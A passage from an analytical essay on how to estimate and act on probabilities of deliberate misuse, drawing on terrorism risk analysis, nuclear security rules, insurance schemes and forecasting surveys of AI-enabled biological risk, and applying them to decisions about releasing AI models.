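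The advice to hedge also depends on light protection working almost as well as heavy protection. If splitting the budget only reduced deaths from a successful attack to 500,000, its worst-case expected toll would be 360,000, and defending heavily against B would be the robust choice.

A more serious limit for decisions about releasing AI models is that the example assumes a fixed budget and an attacker who definitely exists. Compared with no defence, splitting the budget saves between 480,000 and 576,000 lives, which would justify almost any expense. If the chance that such an attacker exists is one in a million, the same defence saves about half a life on average. The defender can use robust optimisation to decide how to divide the money in both cases, but not how much to spend. A company deciding whether to release a model faces a question closer to how much to spend, so it needs a view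 about the probability that such an attacker exists, which the example sets to 1.

Brown and Cox's own numbers don't support their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans. They reason that only then might he decide against attacking, and the probability of an attempt does fall, from 100% to 72%. But every attempt now succeeds, so expected deaths without any defence are 720,000, the same as with research on B alone and more than the 600,000 with no research. Across the three cases, the probability of a successful attack on an undefended target varies much less, from 60% to 72%, than the probability that the attacker chooses A, which ranges from zero to 40%.

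Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, reached a more general version of the advice to hedge. They worked out how best to divide a budget among sites when each unit of money reduces the damage at a site by a constant amount. The defender should concentrate the money where it does the most good if the threat is a chance event, but spread it to reduce the damage at whichever site would suffer most if the threat is an adversary.

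In a hypothetical example, a hit on one port would cause $100 million in damage and a hit on another $80 million. A defender has ten units of money to divide between them, and each unit cuts the damage by $4 million at the first port or $6 million at the second. If a storm is equally likely to strike either port, the defender should spend everything on the second. Damage would then be $100 million at the first port or $20 million at the second, an average of $60 million. But an attacker would strike the first port and cause $100 million. If the defender instead spends eight units on the first port and two on the second, the damage is $68 million at either, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing. Compared with spending everything on the second port, this split adds $8 million to the average damage if the threat is a storm and prevents $32 million in damage if it is an attacker.

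How far this applies to AI depends on how easily attackers can switch methods. If one model refuses a criminal's request, the criminal can reword it or try another company's model, so a developer that blocks a single route may achieve little. But better cyber safeguards are unlikely to make a ransomware gang take up biological weapons, so a company has less reason to hedge between those two threats.

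### Records that point the wrong way

Brown and Cox invent a record of 2,111 attacks to show how even a long record could mislead. Attackers tried type A 1,100 times and succeeded 505 times (46%). They tried type B 1,011 times and succeeded 110 times (11%). Type A seems to be the greater weakness, so a defender able to fix only one would fix type A.

But the attackers know that some of them are elite and others ordinary. Elite attackers succeeded in 500 of 1,000 attempts at A (50%) and in 10 of 11 attempts at B (91%). Ordinary attackers succeeded in 5 of 100 attempts at A (5%) and in 100 of 1,000 attempts at B (10%). Type B is easier for both groups and looks harder in the combined record only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it. If the defender strengthens A and everyone moves to B, successes would rise from 615 to about 1,029 out of the same 2,111 attacks.

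Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It could easily occur in an AI company's records of misuse. The records might show that few people who ask for help with some attack make any progress, but most of those people may be novices, while the experts have so far focused on something else.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, had already objected that the multiplication formula ignores correlations among its three parts. Suppose that on half of all nights a plant has good guards, an attack has a 1% chance of happening, and an attack would succeed 10% of the time. On the other nights the guards are poor and the figures are 9% and 90%. The averages are 5% and 50%, which multiply to 2.5%. The actual chance of a successful attack is 4.1%, because attacks are more likely when the guards are poor.

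The multiplication gives the right answer if the probability of success means the share of real attempts that succeed, which here is 82%. An expert who inspects the plant without asking when attackers come will say 50%. Experiments on AI uplift have the same problem. A study that gives a model to randomly chosen volunteers measures how often those volunteers succeed, but people who attempt real attacks choose to do so partly because they think they can succeed.

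Cox also objects that separately estimated risks can't simply be added together, for instance when the same group could carry out any one of several attacks but only one. He argues that a defender can't decide where to spend from risk scores alone, because a large risk may be expensive to reduce and a smaller one cheap, and that the three numbers are subjective and ambiguous. He proposes instead a two-level model in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves her best off.

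### Deriving the attack probability from the attacker's choice

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), the paper Brown and Cox were responding to, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues treat all probabilities as "conditional on our current state of knowledge". On that view, judging the chance of an attack is not fundamentally different from judging the chance of a flood or a mechanical failure. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the critics' methods would work on real terrorism problems.

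Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answer that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. The first point is correct, though it doesn't show how often the formula fails in practice. The second goes too far. A poker player who can't see her opponent's cards can't know whether he will raise, but she can estimate that he raises with about a third of the hands he might hold, and bet accordingly. Her estimate is less informed than his would be, but it is a reasonable summary of what she knows, which is all that Ezell and colleagues claim for a probability. It may still be a poor estimate, and an analyst who asks only "how likely is an attack?" may never consider what the attacker knows.

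*Adversarial Risk Analysis*, by Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), developed a framework that combines statistical risk analysis with game theory. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, by Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), explains how the framework produces attack probabilities. The defender assigns probabilities to the goals the attacker might have and to the estimates he might make of his chances of success. She draws one combination of goals and estimates at random from these distributions, works out the attacker's best action given that combination, and records it. After thousands of draws, the share in which he attacks is her probability of an attack.

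In a simple example, suppose a criminal will attack a hospital's computers if his expected gain is more than $150,000, enough to cover his costs and the risk of prison. The defender thinks the criminal values success at $1 million, $2 million or $4 million and puts his chance of success at 5%, 10% or 20%, with all nine combinations equally likely. The expected gain is above $150,000 in six of the nine, so the probability of an attack is 67%. If a safeguard halves the criminal's chance of success and he knows it, the expected gain is above $150,000 in only three, and the probability falls to 33%.

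If the attacker judges his chances correctly, the probability of a successful attack falls from 9.4% to 2.8%. An analyst who treated the probability of an attempt as fixed would have predicted a fall to only 4.7%. By the same reasoning, a model that doubled criminals' chances of success could more than double the number of successful attacks.

In this approach the attack probability is an output that changes with the defence, which answers Brown and Cox's main objection. They accept that analysts can model what the attacker may learn, for example with decision trees, and they object to analysts who put in a number instead. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) applies the approach to an organisation choosing its security controls. The attacker observes the preventive controls before deciding what to do, and the defender then makes a decision about recovery if the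 attack succeeds.

The method still needs judgements about motives and beliefs, and Banks and colleagues admit that the probability of each action by the opponent is the hardest quantity to obtain. The defender may not know how her opponent makes decisions, so they suggest spreading the probability over several possibilities, such as one-third each for an attacker who seeks a game-theoretic equilibrium, one who doesn't think strategically and one who thinks a single step ahead. If the attacker is also trying to predict her, she has to model his model of her, and so on. Eventually she runs out of information, and they suggest that she use a deliberately uninformative distribution at that point, though the final figure may depend heavily on it.

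Banks and colleagues argue that standard game theory leads to expensive defences because it assumes opponents will do the most damaging thing possible, when real opponents are often less ruthless and less calculating.

### Many attackers and few

Brown and Cox's examples involve one attacker whose decision determines the outcome. Ransomware and online fraud involve thousands of attackers, and the total number of attempts may be easier to predict than any one person's choice. If 10,000 attempts a year are expected and the attackers decide independently, the actual number will be within 100 of that in about two years out of three. But if serious attempts at a biological attack occur once every 50 years on average, a typical year has none, and one new group can greatly change the rate.

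The number of attackers also determines how much the analyst's starting assumptions matter. Banks and colleagues give a formula for predicting an opponent's next action from his past ones. The defender gives each action a starting weight, adds the number of times she has seen that action, and divides by the total for all actions. Suppose there are two kinds of attack, and one analyst starts with a weight of 1 on each while another starts with 10 on each. After 300 attacks of one kind and 100 of the other, the first analyst puts the chance that the next attack is of the more common kind at 75%, and the second puts it at 74%. After a single attack, the first puts the chance that the next is of the same kind at 67%, and the second puts it at 52%.

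This arithmetic holds only if attackers decide independently. A police operation may shut down a market that thousands of criminals use, or a new AI model may help all of them at once. Many would then change their behavior together, and last year's count would be a poor guide to the next. But with so many attacks, analysts would see the change within weeks or months and could measure how many criminals switched methods. Nobody can do this with a handful of would-be mass killers. The division between threats with many attackers and those with few doesn't exactly match the one between cyber and biological attacks, since perhaps only a few groups could shut down a national power grid.

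Insurers use models that suit frequent harms. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025; a different Ezell) starts from one in the cyber-insurance literature, in which harmful events arrive at random at a steady average rate and each causes a random loss. The total loss is the sum over all events. A steady rate is a reasonable first guess for petty fraud but a bad one for an attacker who waits for a more capable AI model. Carpenter and colleagues are more concerned that nobody can specify the losses without some idea of what could go wrong.

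### Threats without precedent

An event can be unprecedented without anyone having planned it, as the first failure of a new type of reactor would be. The lack of a precedent is therefore a separate objection to misuse probabilities from the objection that attackers adapt, and modelling the attacker's choices does not remove it.

Part of the objection is that there is no reference class of similar past cases, which the frequency reading of probability requires. This lack is usually partial. No one has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks that killed thousands, but there are records of groups that sought biological weapons, and experiments can measure uplift, the added capability AI gives people. Evidence is scarcest on groups that seek such weapons with AI's help and on attempts that succeed.

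A forecast based on past data can also look better than it is. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US military system for predicting political crises, whose targets included 80% accuracy. Simple models that mostly predicted no change in each country came close to the targets, but by construction they missed every new outbreak of conflict. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts every year that no AI-assisted mass killing will occur will have an excellent record until the first one occurs.

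A harder problem is that analysts may not have thought of the attack that eventually happens. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They contrast AI with medicine, where a regulator worried that a new drug may damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and only needs to estimate how often it occurs. They argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes. *Acts of Nature and Potential Acts of Terrorists*, an article on protecting water systems, goes further, arguing that if some possible acts are unknowable, analysts can't assign probabilities even to the acts they know about.

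That stronger claim seems wrong. An analyst can give a 1% chance to one attack, 2% to another and leave some probability for "something else", just as a doctor can think a patient probably has flu without naming every possible disease. She can also define an event by its result, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 1,000 people, which covers methods nobody has imagined. But she has no good way to decide how much probability to give those methods. The total for the listed scenarios is therefore a minimum, assuming their estimates are right. The missing scenarios can affect the decision only if that minimum is below the break-even probability.

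Carpenter and colleagues propose to shrink the unimagined category by having some teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios and separate teams of insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost, repeating the process many times. Their model of the process supports keeping the two groups independent. They take the idea from US terrorism insurance, in which the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. One of these is a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, described down to the street corner and the wind direction. The scenario makes an unprecedented event concrete, but insurers have to estimate only what the attack would cost them if it happened. The AI proposal also asks underwriters to estimate the probability, which is the part that critics doubt.

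Experts may also disagree about how an attack would work, as in the earlier case of instructions and laboratory skill. Suppose that releasing an AI model adds a 1% risk if attackers mainly lack instructions, and 0.01% if they mainly lack skill. With the earlier break-even probability of 0.4%, a company should withhold the model if it thinks the first view has more than about a 39% chance of being right. The decision then depends on which of the two attackers mainly lack, which laboratory experiments can investigate.

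### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Robust decision making, a method associated with the RAND researcher Robert Lempert, postpones the question of likelihood. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) object to planning around a single best estimate of the future. Their analysts use computers to test each of a set of possible policies in many plausible futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* illustrates the later steps with flood protection. After the first results, the analysts may try a new arrangement of flood walls or change the set of futures, and they then repeat the tests.

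An invented example with three policies and three futures shows how this might work for an AI release. The figures are net benefits in billions of dollars. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available policy in that future.

| Policy | Model gives attackers little help | Real help, few attackers | Real help, many attackers | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
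| Open release | +2 | −1 | −20 | 20 |
| Restricted release | +1.5 | +1.2 | −1 | 1 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Restricted release has the smallest worst-case regret, and the company can see this without agreeing on how likely each future is. Lempert has applied the method mainly to problems such as climate change. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) argues that searching for better predictions about such problems can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

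The analysts still judge likelihood, however, when they choose which futures to consider. If they add one in which attackers easily get round the restrictions, so that restricted release loses $15 billion, the largest regret for restricted release becomes $15 billion and holding back becomes the best policy. The analysts have to decide whether this future is plausible enough to include, and it is hard to see how they could do that without some idea of how likely it is.

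Probabilities also come back if the company looks for a policy that does acceptably well in most futures. In the table, restricted release brings a gain in two futures out of three. If the analysts divide the future with many attackers into three, according to the kind of attack, it brings a gain in only two out of five, although nothing about the world has changed. Counting futures gives each one the same weight, which amounts to treating them as equally likely. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss whether the appeal of such rules comes from an unstated reliance on probabilities, and ask why a decision-maker should settle for a policy that is good enough when a better one may be available.

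Once the company knows which futures matter, it can instead assign them probabilities explicitly. If it gives the three futures in the table equal weight, restricted release is worth about $0.57 billion on average, and is better than holding back as long as the chance that attackers easily get round the restrictions is below about 3.6%. This is another break-even probability, but it concerns one specific failure, which testers can investigate by trying to get round the restrictions themselves.

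## How attack probabilities fared in counterterrorism and nuclear security

In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess the threat of biological weapons every two years, to help the government decide which biodefence research and preparations to fund. The department completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006 and asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, to review the method. In *A Call for Change*, published in 2008, the council's committee reported mathematical mistakes, needless complexity and a basic flaw in how the department represented terrorists. It advised against using the assessment for decisions until the department fixed these problems.

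The department had asked the committee to look at alternatives to probability, such as fuzzy logic, and the committee concluded that "no alternative is needed". But it objected to where the department's probabilities came from and how the department reported them.

### A probability for every choice

The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each later step. Each branch has a probability that depends on the steps before it, and analysts multiply the probabilities along a path to get the probability of the whole scenario. For example, if a group has a 20% chance of choosing an outdoor target, a 10% chance of then choosing anthrax and a 50% chance of then producing enough of it, the probability of all three is 1%.

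The department's tree had 17 stages, according to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies' review. The stages included how often terrorists would attack, which of eight kinds of target and 28 biological agents they would choose, how they would produce and transport the agent, and whether the authorities would intervene. A complete tree would have had about a billion paths. The analysts instead solved a separate tree for each agent, the largest of which had 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in 10 billion, given the use of its agent, and would kill tens of thousands of people. If it killed 20,000, it would add 0.000002 expected deaths to the total. The results were therefore sums of many tiny products that nobody could check one by one.

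For each branch, a group of experts agreed on an expected probability, and reportedly also on a low and a high figure. The analysts turned these into a probability distribution and drew from it at random 500 times for each agent. The committee understood from the documentation that most of the experts worked for Battelle Memorial Institute, the contractor that built the model. The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008), a rebuttal of the committee's draft, states instead that intelligence analysts supplied the probabilities of terrorists' choices. Both accounts could be right if different experts handled different stages.

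The committee's main objection was that the model used experts' guesses about terrorists' choices as fixed inputs. If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than anyone had thought, the model's estimate of deaths from that agent would rise, but the probability that terrorists choose it would stay the same until someone asked the experts again. The committee wanted the model to calculate these probabilities from what the attackers are trying to achieve and what they can see of the defences. Brown and Cox later based their theoretical case on the same objection.

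The committee also wanted to remove the stage for the frequency of attacks, which it called "a distracting embellishment", and the stage for repeated attacks. The department had miscalculated how many attacks a group would complete before the authorities stopped it. If each further attack has a 90% chance of getting through, the expected total is 10. The department's formula gave 1.25, and Battelle's replacement gave 91. The committee thought even a correct formula would be little use, because after one attack the country would change its defences and every other probability in the tree would be out of date.

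A model that leaves out how often attacks are attempted can show how bad an attack would be and which kind to worry about most, but not whether to expect one every ten years or every ten thousand.

The department's classified results had the same gap for another reason. The department divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents and did not report the total. Three agents expected to cause 60, 30 and 10 deaths a year would have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and so would three agents expected to cause 6, 3 and 1. The committee pointed out that if cheap detectors and fast quarantines cut the expected harm from every agent to a third, the relative figures would stay the same. The department replied that its clients in the White House had asked for relative risk, and that it could undo the division at "a push of a button". Relative figures can help an official divide a fixed budget, but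 an AI company can't use them to decide on a release because they don't show how large the risk is.

The committee also advised the department to save computing time by collecting single probabilities instead of low and high figures. It showed that the expected number of deaths depends only on the average of each distribution, so an expert who thinks a probability is equally likely to be 10% or 30% has the same effect on the result as one who says 20%. This advice is correct for anyone who decides by expected deaths, but it discards the evidence of how unsure the experts were, which a reader might want before relying on the result.

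### How the department answered

The department argued that its probabilities accounted for intelligent attackers because the analysts had considered terrorists' aims before giving a figure. One committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed at a meeting that analysts could do this. But the committee reported that it saw no evidence of the thorough analysis such judgements would need, which would involve assessing thousands of conditional probabilities.

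The Department of Homeland Security's better argument was that the committee's proposed models were unrealistic, because they assumed the terrorist always takes the option that does the most damage, and no terrorist knows which option that is. Even the US government could not always predict the consequences of biological attacks after a decade of work on them. A realistic model would need data on what damage the terrorists *expect*, which nobody had. The committee described its approach as giving a "conservative" estimate, so the two sides disagreed less on this than it seemed. The later method of adversarial risk analysis meets both complaints in principle, though someone still has to specify the attacker's beliefs.

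The department conceded one mathematical mistake but said it had not affected the results. It also reported that a simpler scoring method, run in parallel, had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. This agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but if both methods relied on the same beliefs about terrorists, it is little evidence that those beliefs were correct.

Ezell and colleagues, one of whom had managed the assessment, also defended numbers in general, on the grounds that officials who don't use them use words instead. In 1951 US intelligence described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". State Department staff took this to mean odds well below even. Sherman Kent, a senior official on the board that produced the estimate, told them he had meant 65–35 in favour. He then asked his co-authors what odds they had had in mind when they agreed to the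 wording, and their answers ranged from 80–20 in favour to 80–20 against. Had they used numbers, they would have seen that they disagreed, though they would have been no better informed about Soviet plans.

Ezell and colleagues also concede that absolute probabilities of attack are very hard to get from experts, but they think comparisons are easier. An analyst who can't say how likely a nuclear attack is in the next ten years may still be confident that an attack with stolen hospital radiation sources is more likely, because it is technically simpler. This supports using expert judgement to rank threats, but gives much less support to the absolute figures that a risk threshold requires.

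### What the 2010 review found

Congress asked for a broader inquiry, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) examined six of the department's models and processes. The committee found only the analysis of natural hazards good enough to support decisions, because nobody had tested the validity and reliability of the others.

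The comparison with floods is useful because flood estimates are not very precise either. A river may have 50 to 100 years of records, but engineers need to know about the flood that comes once in 1,000 years, so they also use geological traces of ancient floods and physical models. Even in mature fields, the committee notes, estimates are commonly uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more. A wide range was acceptable if people knew how wide it was. Flood analysts routinely compare predictions with what happened and record where their models fail, a practice that terrorism analysts lacked.

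One method for assessing terrorism risk combined experts' scores for fences, gates and guards into a regional index. In an example for central Chicago with made-up data, new security measures raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78, which officials described as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The committee could not tell what had fallen by 31.06%. If the index was accurate only to within 20%, the first figure could have been 63 and the second 55, so the measures might have reduced security.

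The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which distributes homeland-security grants, reduced the role of attack likelihood in its grant formula. It set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant because it lacked the staff to assess them all. It gave threat a weight of 20% and consequences 80%, and for some programmes it cut the weight on threat to 10% to rely less on assumptions about terrorists. Population dominated the rest of the formula. But a formula based on population still contains an assumption about likelihood. A city of 8 million scores 80 times as high as a town of 100,000, which matches the difference in expected harm only if terrorists are equally likely to attack each place and equally likely to succeed there. The committee thought the programmes were reasonably run, given the politics, and asked the agency to be open about what it was measuring.

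The Department of Homeland Security had meanwhile produced another edition of its bioterrorism assessment. It had corrected its mistake, changed how it calculated relative risk and promised to adopt every "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendation. The 2010 committee called the changes incremental. The model still used fixed probabilities for terrorists' decisions, and only its developers could run it. The Department of Health and Human Services, which buys the country's emergency vaccines and drugs, had declined to rely on either the 2006 or the 2008 results. Its staff had received a document without the software or data, so they couldn't test how changing an assumption would affect the results. They wanted, for example, to group all attacks whose victims would need help breathing, because those attacks require the same preparations. A Homeland Security official answered that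 other customers, including the Defense Department and the White House, were satisfied.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made a complaint related to the missing attempt rate. It said the department's process emphasised high-consequence scenarios and paid little attention to what was known about adversaries' intentions, so the results did not show how worried to be about bioterrorism compared with other threats.

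One success in the 2010 review depended on an estimate of damage, which rests on physics, and not on the likelihood of attack. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey was considering how to protect one of its structures from a bomb. A computer simulation changed its leaders' minds by showing that the damage could be worse than the authority's engineers had judged. Analysts then estimated how far different combinations of reinforcement and security would reduce the risk, and the leaders chose one they could afford.

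### Estimates of nuclear terrorism

The Department of Homeland Security had borrowed its method from nuclear safety, where Norman Rasmussen led the first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents. His study assumed that failures are basically random, and the 2010 review quotes his 1976 warning that "such an assumption is surely not valid" for deliberate human action.

Published estimates of the probability of nuclear terrorism differ widely. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) that on the current course an attack on America within ten years was more likely than not. A survey of security experts that Senator Richard Lugar published in 2005 gave an average of about 29% for a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Matthew Bunn, also at Harvard, got 29% too, using illustrative inputs, in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of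 Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). The political scientist John Mueller listed 20 barriers a group must overcome to build and use a bomb. If the group has a 50% chance of overcoming each one, its chance of success is about one in a million. If it has a one-in-three chance at each, its chance of success is about one in 3.5 billion.

These figures differ partly because they describe different events. Mueller's applies to one group's attempt, and the survey's to everybody in the world over a decade. A calculation with 20 steps is also very sensitive to the probability given to each step. Raising it from 50% to 80% raises the result from one in a million to 1.2%. The steps are also related, since a group that has overcome ten barriers is probably more skilled or better funded than most and has a better chance at the eleventh. An analyst who uses the average group's chances at every step will get too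 low a figure.

The decade after these estimates passed without a nuclear attack, but this is only weak evidence against the higher ones. A forecast of 29% still implied a 71% chance of no attack, so the outcome favours a forecast of practically zero over 29% by only about 1.4 to 1, and over 50% by 2 to 1. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (2017), Robert Downes and Christopher Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk". The geographer John Adams uses this term for risks on which the evidence is too thin for experts to agree, so that their judgements reflect what they already believed about terrorists, technology and governments. The Lugar survey averaged such judgements, so few of its respondents may hold the resulting figure.

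*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies report requested by the Defense Department, reviews the strengths and weaknesses of the available methods. It gives no probability of its own.

### Specifying the attacker instead

Nuclear plants need security before experts agree on the probability of an attack, so their regulators use a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and die. They may split into several groups and may have automatic weapons, explosives, a vehicle bomb and an insider's help. Details such as the number of attackers are secret. The rule doesn't assign a probability to such an attack. An operator must show that its guards and barriers would stop one, and the commission checks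 this by staging mock attacks about every three years.

This replaces an unanswerable question with one that people can test. It resembles a capability threshold for AI, but it describes what the attacker can do instead of what the model can do. The difficulty is then in choosing the attacker. Someone has to decide why a plant should prepare for a truck bomb of one size but not for one twice as large, or for an airliner, which the commission left out when it revised the rule in 2007. Capability alone can't justify the line, because a large enough army could overrun any plant. The commission's criteria include what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against, so the choice depends on cost and feasibility as well as on which attackers are judged realistic. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the commission's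 staff had softened some proposals after the nuclear industry objected. This created the appearance that they had based the threat on what the industry thought it could manage. A written probability might have made the reason for each change easier to see, though it would not have prevented the lobbying.

The same commission once argued that it did not have to consider the risk of an attack because it could not quantify that risk. Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to store spent fuel at its Diablo Canyon plant in California, and a local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the commission to include terrorism in its environmental review. The commission refused. It held that an attack was too remote from its decision to license the site, that an analysis would be meaningless because nobody could determine the risk, that the law did not require worst-case studies, and that security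 secrets did not belong in a public process.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006) the federal appeals court for the western states rejected all four. The judges held that an agency can assess an unlikely event with severe consequences without a precise probability. They also noted that the commission was studying and preparing for terrorist attacks at its plants in other ways, which made it hard to argue that an attack was too speculative to consider. After the ruling, the commission's staff had to write a supplement on how much radiation a plausible attack could release, and they again found no significant impact. The ruling doesn't bind the whole country, and in 2009 another appeals court sided with the commission in a case about a New Jersey reactor because it found that renewing a licence is not closely enough connected to the effects of an attack.

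### Norway's dispute and the strength of knowledge

Norway's general standard for risk assessment, NS 5814, treats risk as a combination of probability and consequence. In 2014 the country's standards body published a standard for deliberate acts, NS 5832, which leaves out probability. It describes risk as the relationship between an asset's value, the threat to it and its vulnerability to that threat. Odd Busmundrud and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared the two approaches in a 2015 report, when Norwegian agencies were using both.

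The newer standard leaves out the word, but its ratings still imply judgments about likelihood. To assess a threat, an analyst has to judge whether anyone has the intention and the ability to attack. If she rates the threat to a ministry as high and the threat to a library as low, she implies that an attack on the ministry is more likely, without saying how much more. The newer approach has the advantage of making her consider the attacker before she settles on a rating, a step the 2008 committee had found missing in Washington.

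Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, has argued for keeping probabilities and reporting how strong the knowledge behind each one is. Roger Flage and Aven proposed a simple rating in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* (2009). Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree, and people understand the processes involved. It is weak if one or more of these conditions clearly fails, and moderate in cases between the two.

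The rating preserves some of the information that would be lost by following the 2008 committee's advice to use averages. Suppose an assessor reports a 0.1% probability that a release leads to an additional attack, and the break-even probability is 0.4%. The company has a comfortable margin if the knowledge behind the figure is strong. If that knowledge is weak, the company might want a larger margin, or might spend money on finding out more before deciding. But the rating doesn't specify how much larger the margin should be, and most estimates of mass-casualty terrorism would get the lowest rating because the data are so thin. The rating is most useful when applied to each part of an estimate. It can show, for example, that the figure for technical success is based on experiments while the figure for attempts is based on three people's opinions.

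### Insurers and the government's share

Insurers have a financial reason to get the probability of terrorism right. Before September 2001, most US commercial policies covered it at no separate charge. Afterwards, reinsurers, who insure the insurers, largely stopped covering it, and modelling companies began to sell terrorism models adapted from those for hurricanes and earthquakes. These models simulate thousands of attacks, each with a target, weapon and location. Modellers estimate the damage from a truck bomb using engineering calculations and records of buildings and the people who work in them. But they rely on expert judgement for how often attacks happen, and some use game theory to work out how attackers choose among targets.

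Many insurers trust the damage figures more than the frequencies. An underwriter may estimate what a truck bomb of several tonnes would cost the company at its worst location, and stop selling policies within a few hundred metres once that loss gets too large. This limits the loss from a single attack without any estimate of how likely the attack is, much as a design basis threat does. A limit on policies within a few hundred metres would not help with nuclear and biological attacks, so property insurers commonly exclude that damage altogether.

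The US government covers much of the remaining risk. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, as amended in 2019, an insurer first pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business the law covers. If industry-wide losses exceed $200 million, the government then pays 80% of the rest, but the scheme does not cover industry losses above $100 billion a year. The government charges insurers nothing in advance and recovers some of the money from policyholders after an attack. Britain's scheme, Pool Re, set up in 1993, charges insurers in advance, and the Treasury provides money if the pool runs out.

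These arrangements make premiums a poor guide to the probability of an attack. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and a $1.2 billion loss from an attack pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, or $400 million altogether, and the government pays $800 million. If the insurer thinks such an attack has a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, its expected loss is $400,000. If it charged that amount, an observer who divided the charge by the full $1.2 billion loss would conclude that the insurer put the chance at 0.03%.

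## What forecasting studies show about numerical estimates of misuse

Forecasting researchers routinely check predictions against what happened, which terrorism analysts seldom did. The researchers collect numerical predictions from many people, wait for the outcomes and score everyone. Since 2022 they have also asked about biological catastrophes, including ones that AI might make more likely.

### A 0.3% risk that rises to 1.5%

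The largest study of AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute questioned 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

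The institute asked how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. It then described 13 abilities that AI models might have and asked how each would change the answer. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that models matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting virology experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

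The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If an epidemic cost $500 billion, as in the earlier release example, that drop of 0.85 percentage points would reduce expected losses by $4.25 billion a year, which a government could compare with the cost of screening.

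None of these figures is a probability of deliberate misuse, because the institute also counts accidental laboratory leaks as human-caused. A respondent who attributes two-thirds of the 0.3% to leaks would put the risk of an attack at 0.1%.

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% also does not measure uplift, because the 0.3% already allows for the chance that models will pass the virology test. To be consistent, a forecaster who gives both estimates must put that chance at no more than 20%, since 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. With a 10% chance, the implied risk if models fail the test is about 0.17%, so the risk is nine times as high if they pass, rather than five times.

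Most participants expected models to pass the test only after 2030. In April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match a group of top virologists on the test. To be consistent with her earlier answers, a participant should then have revised her estimate to about 1.5%.

### How far apart the forecasters were

The bars on the institute's chart for the 2025 study are 95% confidence intervals for the median. They show how much the median might have changed with a different sample of experts. Individual experts can disagree widely even when the bar is narrow.

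A follow-up study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Its question was slightly broader than the one in 2025 because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, although the o3 result was public by then. People may react more strongly to a test result they are asked to imagine than to a real one, but the two surveys had different respondents, and group medians need not be consistent in the way one person's beliefs should be.

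A quarter of the 77 respondents gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more. For an outbreak that costs $1 trillion, the expected loss is at most $50 million a year on the first group's estimates and at least $10 billion on the second's. A programme that removed the whole risk for $500 million a year would therefore seem wasteful to the first group but well worth the money to the second. These estimates fail the earlier test, that competent assessors' numbers should lead to the same decision, over a wide range of decisions.

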